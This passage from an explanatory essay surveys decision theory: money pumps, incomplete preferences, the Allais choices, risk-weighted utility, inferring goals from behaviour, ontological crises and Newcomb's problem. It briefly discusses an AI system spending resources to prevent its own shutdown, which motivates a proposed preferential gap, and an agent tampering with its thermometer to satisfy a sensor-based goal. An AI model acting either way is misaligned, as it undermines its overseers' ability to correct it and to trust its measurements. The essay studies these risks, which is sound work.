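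They can fix this by signing a contract before the offers start. Under the contract, John and David each give up their veto with some probability, and they choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The contract's only effect is to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, and each replacement is worth 1 to David and 1 to John. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same trick works whenever a system prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. If a system has no such set of three, its preferences already fit a utility function.

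Thornley replies that the veto rule causes the trouble, not the gaps. A pair who could foresee both swaps would take them without needing a contract, because the result is better for both of them than staying with mushroom. If they couldn't foresee the second swap, they wouldn't know they had missed anything, so they would have no reason to change. A far-sighted designer might still fill the gaps for a short-sighted system, as Wentworth and Lorell suggest, but that argument is no longer about what the system itself would do.

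Wentworth answers that real agents are usually somewhere in between. They think about the future but don't know which offers they will get. Suppose that if the pair accept the anchovy, there is an even chance they can later swap it for pepperoni. Accepting leads either to pepperoni, which they prefer to mushroom, or to anchovy, which they don't rank against mushroom. It seems plausible that an option which might turn out better and can't turn out worse is the better option, and on that principle they must accept.

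Thornley rejects that principle for agents with gaps because it produces a cycle. The earlier example of the egg and the album can be extended to two lotteries decided by the same coin toss. The first gives the album minus $1 on heads and the egg plus $1 on tails. The second gives the egg minus $1 on heads and the album plus $1 on tails.

- The album beats the first lottery, because it is better on heads and unranked on tails.
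- The first lottery beats the egg, because it is unranked on heads and better on tails.
- The egg beats the second lottery, because it is better on heads and unranked on tails.
- The second lottery beats the album, because it is unranked on heads and better on tails.

An agent that followed the principle would be as vulnerable as the professor. Thornley concludes that the pair may reasonably have no preference between keeping the mushroom and taking their chances. Wentworth suspects that small, tidy decision problems make this approach look better than it is, and neither of them has shown what happens in large, messy ones.

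Whether capable agents fill their preferential gaps matters in practice because Thornley has proposed giving AI systems such a gap between shutting down earlier and shutting down later, so that they would not spend resources to prevent or cause a shutdown. If capable systems tend to fill their gaps, the proposal may not work. He concedes that an agent has no obvious reason to protect a gap, since filling it would never lead the agent to pick something it now likes less. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker says that competition gives systems a strong reason not to let others drain their resources, but no similar reason to avoid preferences that depend on what they already have. The other speaker expects powerful AI systems to take any free gain.

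### The Allais choices

Independence has faced a famous counterexample since 1953, when the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices between lotteries. Each lottery has 100 tickets.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Second choice, safe | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
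| Second choice, risky | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take the safe lottery in the first choice and the risky one in the second. Both choices seem sensible. In the first, you could end up with nothing by turning down a certain million. In the second, you will probably get nothing either way, so it seems worth giving up one ticket for a prize five times as large.

No utility function for money fits both choices. Taking the safe lottery in the first requires

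*u*($1m) > 0.89 × *u*($1m) + 0.10 × *u*($5m) + 0.01 × *u*($0)

and subtracting 0.89 × *u*($1m) from both sides leaves 0.11 × *u*($1m) > 0.10 × *u*($5m) + 0.01 × *u*($0). Taking the risky lottery in the second choice requires exactly the reverse. The two choices differ only in what tickets 1 to 89 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same in both lotteries, so under independence they shouldn't matter. Some defenders of the theory reply that winning nothing after passing up a certain million is a worse outcome than simply winning nothing. But we can also imagine someone who cares only about the money and still chooses this way.

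Buchak thinks that such a person can be perfectly rational, and she has a rival theory to accommodate them. To utilities and probabilities she adds a third element, a function *r* that represents how much weight the agent gives to the better possibilities. To evaluate a lottery, the agent starts with the utility of its worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, she adds the gain in utility multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. With outcomes numbered from worst to best,

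REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + … + *r*(*p*ₙ) × (*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁)

Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is the same as ordinary expected utility if *r*(*p*) = *p*. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* gives the example of Rhoda, for whom *r*(*p*) = *p*². Rhoda values an even chance of 100 or nothing at 25 rather than 50.

Suppose that Rhoda's utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million. Then the Allais lotteries come out like this:

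| | Expected utility | Rhoda's REU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First choice, safe | 1 | 1 |
| First choice, risky | 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| Second choice, safe | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| Second choice, risky | 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 |

Someone with the same utilities who maximised expected utility would take the risky lottery both times. Rhoda chooses as Allais described.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that Rhoda is bad at estimating what her options are worth. Suppose she can bet on heads, bet on tails, or decline to bet and receive 50. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other pays nothing. Rhoda values each bet at 25, whereas an expected utility maximiser values each at 50. Her squared errors therefore add up to 75² + 25² = 6,250, and the maximiser's to 50² + 50² = 5,000. Buchak replies that only Rhoda's set of estimates is dominated,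 not any of her actions. That seems a good answer, unless the purpose of valuing an option is to predict how it will turn out rather than to decide whether to take it.

### Does Rhoda lose anything?

Gustafsson's money pump for people with the Allais preferences doesn't assume completeness, unlike his arguments for full transitivity and for the strong form of independence. With Allais's numbers, it works roughly as follows. A coin toss will give a woman either the risky lottery from the first choice or the safe lottery from the second. After the toss, she can pay $2 to swap it for the other lottery in the same choice. She prefers the other lottery in either case, so she will pay.

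Before the toss, her overall chances are 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. If she is going to swap whichever way the coin lands, her chances are the same, but she will be $2 poorer. If she foresees this, she will pay $1 before the toss to stop anyone from offering her the swap, even though she could have kept the dollar and refused it.

Johanna Thoma, in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), argues that pumps like this don't show that the woman is bad at pursuing her ends. Thoma's example is Frieda, who has the Allais preferences and faces the second choice in two stages. First she learns whether the winning ticket is one of the first 89. If it isn't, she chooses between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Beforehand, Frieda wants to take the risk, but once tickets 1 to 89 are ruled out, she prefers the certain million and takes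 it. She would therefore pay beforehand to bind herself to the risky option, which is a sure loss compared with choosing that option without paying when the time came.

Thoma replies with a dilemma about what Frieda's ends are. Suppose they include her attitudes to lotteries as such, so that she wants certainty for its own sake when she can get it. Then, when she takes the million, she is choosing what she most wants from the available options, and we can't criticise her. But this is far too permissive, because we also couldn't criticise someone who wanted certainty so badly that she picked an option that is worse whatever happens, just to know what she will get.

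If Frieda's ends instead concern only outcomes, we can criticise her for paying to bind herself, since she loses money and gains nothing she ultimately cares about. But her preference for the certain million is then only a view about means, so she can set it aside and take the risk as she intended. She avoids the loss and keeps her Allais preferences. Thoma doesn't say which account of ends is correct, and she doesn't need to, because neither shows that Frieda must obey independence.

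Gustafsson would object that Frieda can't rationally choose against the preference she has at the time. His case against the Allais preferences therefore rests on the same assumption as his case against gaps, that only what lies ahead may count. But Frieda's position is harder than that of the egg's owner, because she has to override a preference and the owner only has to break a tie.

Gustafsson gives what he calls almost a money-pump argument for continuity. A patient who refuses any risk of death, however small, would pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of one in a trillion, or one in a trillion trillion. That looks extravagant, but it isn't a full money pump because she gets a lower risk of death in return.

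### What people choose

People don't reliably meet the conditions, whether or not they ought to. Thoma cites an experiment by Morrison (1967) as evidence that many people make the Allais choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists other departures that psychologists have documented. People's choices change with the wording of the options, they care more about losses than about equal gains, and they misjudge very high and very low probabilities.

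Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour often treat such departures as noise. In the most common model, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β × EU), where β measures how consistent the person is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she approaches a perfect maximiser. The model allows for mistakes, but when β is positive, she is always more likely to pick a better option than a worse one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's departures are systematic. Someone who makes the Allais choices every time isn't making random mistakes, so no value of β will make the model fit her behaviour.

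### What language models choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested how well utility functions describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they preferred, "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, because a model's answer can vary.

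They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, choosing the numbers that best fitted the answers. On this model, the probability that a language model picks *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns a difference of zero into a probability of one half and a large positive difference into a probability close to 1.

The larger models fitted a utility function best. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of them. The researchers also tested lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The more capable a model was, the closer its utility for a lottery came to the average utility of the prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more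 than 60% of the time.

These results are evidence that the answers aren't arbitrary, but they provide little evidence about whether the preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues treated decisive answers as a sign of complete preferences, but a model that may only answer "A" or "B" can't report a gap in its preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe the same problem in people. Someone forced to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently on different occasions, and so look irrational when she isn't. To find a gap, a researcher would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the answers shift, as with the egg and the dollar.

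Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven models, all small enough to download and run, every pair from sets of 50 items. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording and the order of the options.

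Suppose a model has one ranking of items, plus random noise of the same kind for every item. If it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than noise could explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. One of them, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

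The method used by Mazeika and colleagues lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others, so not every violation counts against it. With unequal noise, choices based on a single ranking can break the 80% rule. But they can't form a full circle like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because in any pair, the outcome with the higher average utility must be chosen more than half the time.

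Chawla and colleagues often predicted the answers better by assuming that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. They suggest that the model picked these up from its training text, whose many writers had incompatible values. That can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about four rankings for the half-lives of isotopes, which aren't a matter of values. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the runaway car, the cities and the isotopes, but about three for the jokes.

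Even an excellent fit might describe only how a model answers questions about its preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether those preferences affect how well a model works. The researchers fitted 28 sets of utilities by Mazeika and colleagues' method, and each correctly predicted more than 85% of the choices held back for checking. They then gave the models tasks framed as a competition and told them that, if their entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model had ranked that outcome high in some prompts and low in others. If the utilities worked as motives, the entries written for the high-ranked outcomes should have been better. The study compared 8,400 pairs of prompts and reported that the preferences failed to act as incentives.

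## What has to be written into an outcome

The theorems and the money-pump arguments all start from a given list of outcomes. Two people who watch the same agent but list the outcomes differently can disagree about whether its choices are consistent.

Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) describes a dinner guest who politely takes nothing from a fruit basket if it holds one apple, but takes an apple if it holds two. With "apple" and "nothing" as the only outcomes, no utility function fits both choices, because the first requires "nothing" to have the higher utility and the second rules that out. Her choices also break a rule, often taken for granted by economists, that someone who picks an option from a list should still pick it after other options are removed.

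The guest's choices make sense because she likes apples but dislikes taking the last one. The two outcomes leave out that dislike. If "takes an apple and leaves one" has a utility of 2, "takes nothing" 1 and "takes the last apple" 0, she maximises utility both times. Sen concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something about the person's aims, values or norms.

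A longer list of options can also give the chooser information. In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but he would stay at home if the acquaintance offered him tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, point out that he cares about what kind of house he has tea in. Suppose that tea in a drug-free house is worth 1 to him, staying at home 0.5, and tea in a house where people take cocaine 0. If he thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the house is drug-free, going to tea has an expected utility of 0.9. The offer of cocaine reduces that chance to zero, so he stays at home, even though his utilities haven't changed.

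Bossert and Suzumura prefer to keep the outcomes simple in the apple example. They treat the guest's manners as a constraint that removes "take the apple" from her permitted options when only one is left, and she then chooses the best of what remains. This works, but it forbids her from taking the last apple however hungry she is. If manners only lowered the utility of taking it, enough hunger could outweigh them.

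### When any behaviour will fit

Redescribing outcomes is too easy. The woman in the first money pump preferred a full professorship to an associate one, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. Thoma describes a general way to remove such cycles, by splitting one outcome according to what the agent compared it with. "Full professor who turned down an associate post" can be the best outcome on the woman's list and "full professor who turned down an assistant post" the worst, which removes the cycle. The dean's trades also no longer clearly leave her with a loss, because the job she ends up with now counts as a different outcome from the one she started with, and the $60 may have bought her something.

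The same trick works on any behaviour. We let each outcome include the situation the agent was in and what it did there. We then assign a utility of 1 to every outcome in which the agent does what it actually does in that situation, and 0 to all the others. Each of its actual choices has an expected utility of 1, and every alternative has 0. A chess grandmaster and a toddler pushing the pieces around both maximise a utility function of this kind. But the function is only a list of the agent's behaviour. It can't help us predict the next move, because we would need to know the move to write the function.

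The claim that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility rules out nothing unless we restrict what outcomes may contain. If outcomes may include anything, every system already fits that description. The forecast that advanced AI systems will come to fit it is therefore informative only if it concerns a narrower class of utility functions, such as those that depend on how the world ends up and not on which buttons the system pressed along the way.

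The philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) examines this restriction along with two rivals. Politeness is a sensible reason to distinguish taking the last apple from taking one of two. It's much harder to see why the same job at the same pay should be better or worse because of which other post the woman turned down, so her preferences are still cyclic and she can still be money-pumped. Gustafsson uses a similar rule in his money-pump arguments, so they depend on a view about what it is rational to care about as well as on consistency.

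Baccelli and Mongin take up an objection by the philosopher James Dreier that a rule like Broome's can lead us to credit people with reasons they don't have. A guest who had no interest in manners and chose fruit erratically might make the same two choices, and she would count as consistent under the rule because a polite person would. Baccelli and Mongin would rather distinguish outcomes only where the agent has a preference between them. We can easily check this with the guest, who can tell us about the apple, but it is much harder with more complicated choices.

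In the Allais choices, for example, defenders of expected utility count winning nothing as worse in the first choice, because of the regret. Baccelli and Mongin reply that this includes only one of the regrets. Someone who takes the safe lottery and then sees a ticket from 90 to 99 come up will regret missing $5 million. Once the outcomes include every regret, whether the Allais choices maximise expected utility depends on how the regrets balance. Baccelli and Mongin also object that redescribing the outcomes protects the sure-thing principle only by making it irrelevant, since the two choices no longer differ just in a shared prize, and that it doesn't explain why anyone would choose as Allais described.

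Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, argues against any restriction. A man might prefer banknotes with odd serial numbers and pay a little extra to get them. If this is irrational, then under Broome's rule his utility function can't distinguish between odd and even notes, so he fails to maximise expected utility whenever he pays. Schwarz thinks this puts the mistake in the wrong place, because the man does what he should given what he wants, and the irrationality is in what he wants.

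Schwarz accepts that any behaviour then fits the theory, since we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way. He considers the dispute largely verbal. Economists want to derive laws of supply and demand, so they need utilities that attach to goods and predict what people will buy. Philosophers want a general account of how to pursue goals of any kind, so they need outcomes that include everything the agent cares about.

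He seems right about the banknotes. But on his view, merely fitting the theory is no achievement, and anyone who wants to predict or criticise an agent needs separate evidence of what it cares about.

### Reading goals off behaviour

Watching the agent for longer won't supply that evidence by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into two parts. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants. A planner turns any reward function into a policy, and includes all the agent's skill, biases and blunders. They suppose that an observer knows the agent's whole policy, so that there is nothing more to learn by watching. Even then, very different pairs fit the policy perfectly:

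| Planner | Reward function | What the agent would be like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Produces this policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for what the agent does, 0 for anything else | Perfectly rational |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for what the agent does, 0 for anything else | Always does the worst thing by its own standards |
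| A realistic mixture of sense and bias | Realistic human goals | An ordinary person |
| The same mixture, but applied to the reward with its sign reversed | The exact opposite of those goals | An ordinary person's enemy, who always helps by mistake |

The murderous sibling who gave penicillin had to be wrong about what it does, but here she can know what it does and still give it because her planning is backwards. Further behaviour would not reveal that she is murderous.

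Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. We can compute the policy from any pair that fits, so a program for the pair is nearly a program for the policy. The first three pairs in the table need only the policy and a line or two more, which makes them about as short as any pair can be. The last pair needs only two more minus signs than the realistic one. Choosing the simplest pair therefore doesn't let us distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

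They also argue, but don't prove, that the realistic pair is longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify the exact size of every bias. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer was very short.

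People do judge each other's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. The standard model of noisy choice makes one such assumption, that β, the measure of a person's consistency, is positive. This is very reasonable, but data could never establish it, because reversing the signs of both β and the utilities leaves every prediction unchanged. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that proposals to have AI systems learn people's biases and preferences together face the same difficulty.

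### How much an outcome can hold

An agent who lists her own outcomes at least knows what she cares about. Thoma discusses a rule from the philosopher James Joyce that a description of an outcome is incomplete if some further circumstance would make the agent like the outcome more or less. By that standard, the outcomes in the decision about living on a boat are badly underspecified. Their descriptions include whether there is storm damage that year, but not whether the agent has enough money. If thirty such yes-or-no circumstances mattered, there would be more than a billion possible outcomes.

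Savage called a problem described in this much detail a *grand world*, and a simplified version a *small world*. Joyce thinks that using a small world is rational to the extent that the agent has good reason to believe the grand world would give the same answer. Thoma suggests that a small world might sometimes be sensible even when the agent expects a slightly different answer, because thinking takes time. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, advises including a feature in the description if the choice is sensitive to it and the agent can form a judgement about it. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, for example, would include the chance of rain but not the chance of a dust storm on Mars.

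Savage's theorem also requires the agent to rank *constant acts*, which lead to the same outcome in every state. Detailed outcomes make these acts impossible. Savage uses constant acts to compare outcomes independently of the state in which they occur. A constant act is easy to imagine when the outcome is "$100". But in Bradley's example, a person is deciding whether to buy health insurance, and the value of her income may depend on her health. When she is ill, she may need more money to pay for help, or she may get less enjoyment from it.

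If we fix this by writing her health into the outcome, as in "reduced income, in poor health", a constant act with that outcome would have to give her poor health in every state, even those in which she is well. Savage would instead have her list the aspects of illness that change the value of money, such as how much her friends would help, what public services would provide and how she would feel. As Bradley says, we can rarely do that.

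Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, show that Savage's theory needs only two constant acts, one better than the other, if it assigns utilities only to gambles with finitely many results. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, start with actions described in a simple language and construct the states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences.

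If the value of a prize can depend on the state, Savage's method of measuring beliefs also runs into trouble. The mountaineer's bets gave her a probability of about 0.7 for clear weather. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, explains why the same bets fit other probabilities. Suppose that she really thinks clear weather has a probability of 0.5, but that money is worth 1.4 times as much to her on a clear day as we assumed, and 0.6 times as much on any other day. Then

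0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

so every bet has the same expected utility as before, and she makes exactly the same choices. In general, we can replace each probability *p* with any other positive probability *q*, as long as we multiply the utilities in that state by *p*/*q*.

Savage's conditions don't rule this out. They require her to rank the prizes in the same order whatever the weather, and multiplying by 1.4 or 0.6 doesn't change the order. His theorem gives her a single probability function only if we assume that each prize is worth the same in every state. Without that assumption, Baccelli points out, we could assign the same probabilities to every agent who meets Savage's conditions, however differently they bet. Her utilities are still better determined than her beliefs, because the order of the prizes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them are the same in every state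 she considers possible.

### Whole worlds, and a button

We could avoid deciding what to include by making each outcome a complete physical history of the universe. Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, calls this view *reductive utility* and argues against it. Under this view, if an agent cares about beauty but the world is described only in terms of particles, the utility function has to compute from the particles where the beauty is.

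People who hold the view also tend to expect the utility function to be computable, since the agent has to use it. A computer can't read an infinitely long history, so computability means that, for any margin of error, some program can read a finite part of the history, stop, and give the utility to within that margin.

This rules out some goals that are easy to state. Suppose an agent can press a button on any day. A history in which it ever presses the button is worth 10, and a history in which it never does is worth −10. Each history is a string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the press and a 0 for every other day. A program can search the string for a 1 and return 10 if it finds one. But if the agent never presses the button, the program has to return roughly −10 at some point. Suppose it does so after reading a million zeros. It would then give the same answer for a history in which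 the agent presses the button on the next day, which would be wrong by about 20. The same problem arises however many zeros the program reads before it answers.

Demski's solution is to drop the requirement that the agent can evaluate whole histories. The agent needs only expected utilities for the things it can think about, and it revises them as it goes along. He takes this idea from the decision theory that Jeffrey developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker. If the agent's probability of ever pressing the button is *p*, its expected utility is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. The expected utility begins at 0. After one day without a press, *p* falls to 1/3 and the expected utility to about −3.3, and after two days they are 1/5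 and −6. These expected utilities are easy to calculate, although no program can compute the utility function itself. Pressing the button is worth 10 for certain, so the agent presses it at once.

The case is harder if waiting has some benefit. Demski admits that his preferred kind of agent could then put off pressing the button for ever, always believing that it would press it later. A review published with the essay questions whether we need goals like this, and suggests that theorists should first understand agents with computable utilities. That seems a fair point about priorities, but "press the button at some point" is a fairly ordinary goal, and a theory that excludes it needs to offer a replacement, such as a deadline or a penalty for delay.

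### New outcomes and discarded theories

Everything so far assumes that the agent can describe the outcomes. Bradley holds that standard decision theory is essentially correct for an agent who is aware of every relevant possibility, but doesn't apply to one who isn't.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have proposed that when an agent discovers a new possibility, the probabilities of the old ones should shrink but keep the same ratios. Suppose a patient has thought only of recovery and death, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and then learns that the infection can cause lasting damage. If she gives damage a probability of 0.2, recovery falls to 0.72 and death to 0.08, which is still nine to one. She can't work out from this ratio how likely the damage is or how bad it would be. The rule also seems wrong when the discovery is evidence about the old possibilities, for example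 if the damage mostly affects people who would otherwise have died.

A bigger change happens when an agent replaces its whole theory of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer fundamental or clearly defined objects, and its new model of the world may not include them at all. Its utility function still takes descriptions that the agent no longer uses, so the agent can't evaluate anything until it has translated the function into the terms of its new theory.

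One way round this is to define the utility function over the agent's sensor readings, since the possible readings stay the same when the theory changes. De Blanc rejects this because the builders care about the room, not the thermometer, and an agent whose utility depends only on the readings might tamper with the thermometer.

He proposes mapping each state in the new theory to states in the old one and using the old utilities. His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program searches for a mapping from the new corridor to the old one, and another in the opposite direction, that make each model as good as possible at predicting the other's movements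 and observations. The best result from ten runs was:

| Position in the new corridor | Matching position in the old corridor |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about a half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right-hand end of the new corridor therefore has a utility of 1 and everywhere else has 0, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, needs too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible movements don't change. He suggests finding out how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

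Demski's approach might avoid some of this translation. Agents form beliefs about tables and chairs as well as particles, so an agent could value a warm room directly, without defining warmth in terms of atoms. It would still have to work out what the new physics implies about warmth. The essay's reviewer agrees that the problem is real, but objects that Demski doesn't explain what language the agent's beliefs are in or how its values should respond to new observations. The reviewer prefers a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps the utility function but replaces ordinary averaging with a different kind of expectation, and concedes that this theory also has drawbacks.

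De Blanc's corridor is also an easy case, because the goal was at a landmark that exists in both models. Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second position from the left. Under the same mapping, the second position in the new corridor would have a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. Being nearly in the right place had no value under the original goal, so the 0.5 comes entirely from the translation method, and a different method could have produced a different number.

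## How actions are linked to outcomes

Yudkowsky's penicillin example gives two actions and the probabilities of their outcomes. An agent making a real decision has to work out which actions it can take. It also has to decide what "the probability of an outcome given an action" means, because people who agree on all the facts of a case can still disagree about that probability.

### Who supplies the list

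Whoever describes the decision usually also lists the actions. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, points out that this is true of both Savage's theory and Jeffrey's. Savage's agent takes the best of the available acts, but the theory doesn't represent how she finds out which acts are available. Jeffrey defined an act as something the agent has the power to make true, but left out how she knows what she has the power to make true.

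Suppose the woman with the sick sister isn't sure that there is any penicillin in the house. Then she can't simply choose "administer penicillin". She could instead list the action "look for penicillin and give it if I find it", and account for her doubt in the probabilities. If she has a 0.8 chance of finding some, her sister's chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. This works as long as there is some action she is sure she can take, even if it is only trying.

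Herrmann wants to derive the list from the agent's own beliefs and desires. His agent has probabilities for what she will do, just as she has for the weather. He proposes that she takes herself to control something if its probability rises and falls with its desirability as she learns more. Suppose the woman is about to ask a doctor whether her sister is allergic to penicillin. Learning of an allergy would make the injection much less desirable, and she expects that it would also make her much less likely to give the injection. If she heard that a friend's outdoor wedding was tomorrow, rain tomorrow would become less desirable but no less likely. So she treats the injection as under her control, but not the rain.

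Herrmann leaves open whether passing this test is enough for control, but it seems possible to pass without having control. If a patient's doctor always picks the best treatment, the patient's probability for each treatment will also follow its desirability, even though the doctor makes the choice.

### Two readings of "given"

According to Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, almost all decision theories use expected utility, but they differ over how to interpret the probability of an outcome given an action. On the *evidential* reading, it is an ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely the agent would think the outcome was if she learned that she was going to take the action. On the *causal* reading, it is how likely the action is to bring about the outcome. To estimate this, the agent imagines the world as it will be when she acts, changes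 only her physical act, and works out what would follow.

For penicillin the two readings give the same numbers, but the numbers can differ when an action and an outcome have a common cause. In a standard philosophical example, smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Finding herself about to smoke is bad news for a person, because it suggests that she has the lesion. But giving up smoking would do nothing to prevent cancer. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, giving up would be auspicious but not efficacious.

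### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the most famous case of this kind in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is open and contains $1,000. The other is closed, and she may take either the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor's forecasts have been right 99% of the time.

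| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

On the evidential reading, taking only the closed box makes it 99% likely that the box is full, and taking both makes it 99% likely that it is empty. If each dollar is worth the same to her,

EU(closed box only) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

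EU(both) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Taking only the closed box has the higher evidential value even if the predictor is much less accurate than this, as long as its forecasts are right more than 50.05% of the time.

On the causal reading, the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and nothing she does now can change that. Let *q* be her probability that the box is full. It has to be the same in both calculations:

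EU(closed box only) = *q* × $1,000,000

EU(both) = *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is $1,000 better whatever *q* is. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives both calculations and notes that an agent who reasons causally can expect only $11,000, because the predictor will probably have foreseen her choice.

Defenders of the evidential reading point out that about 99 out of 100 people who take one box leave with $1,000,000, while about 99 out of 100 who take both leave with $1,000. Defenders of the causal reading reply that the people who took one box were given fuller boxes, and that each of them could have left with $1,000 more by taking both. The dispute is unresolved. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that Newcomb's problem supports the causal theory but that examples by the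 philosopher Arif Ahmed support the evidential one, and therefore thinks a new account is needed to get every case right.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) offer a third reading. Their agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. If the predictor made the forecast by computing the same function, a different output would change the forecast as well as the choice, so she takes only the closed box. The lesion doesn't depend on the function's output, so she has no reason to give up smoking.

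This gives attractive answers in both cases, but it is hard to make precise. A function has only one output for a given input, so the agent has to reason about what would follow from a mathematical impossibility. It is also unclear how much the forecast would change if the predictor used only a rough model of her.

### States that don't depend on acts

Savage assigns probabilities to states, so the probabilities stay the same whatever the agent does. Whoever sets up the problem must therefore choose states that are independent of the acts, as Schwarz explains in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*.

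The penicillin example shows what goes wrong when the states depend on the action. Suppose the states are "sister lives" and "sister dies", and the injection is slightly painful, which reduces utility by 0.01. In either state, utility is 0.01 higher without the injection, so withholding the drug seems better whatever the probabilities are. This is absurd, since whether she lives depends on whether she gets the drug. "The infection responds to penicillin" would be a better state to use.

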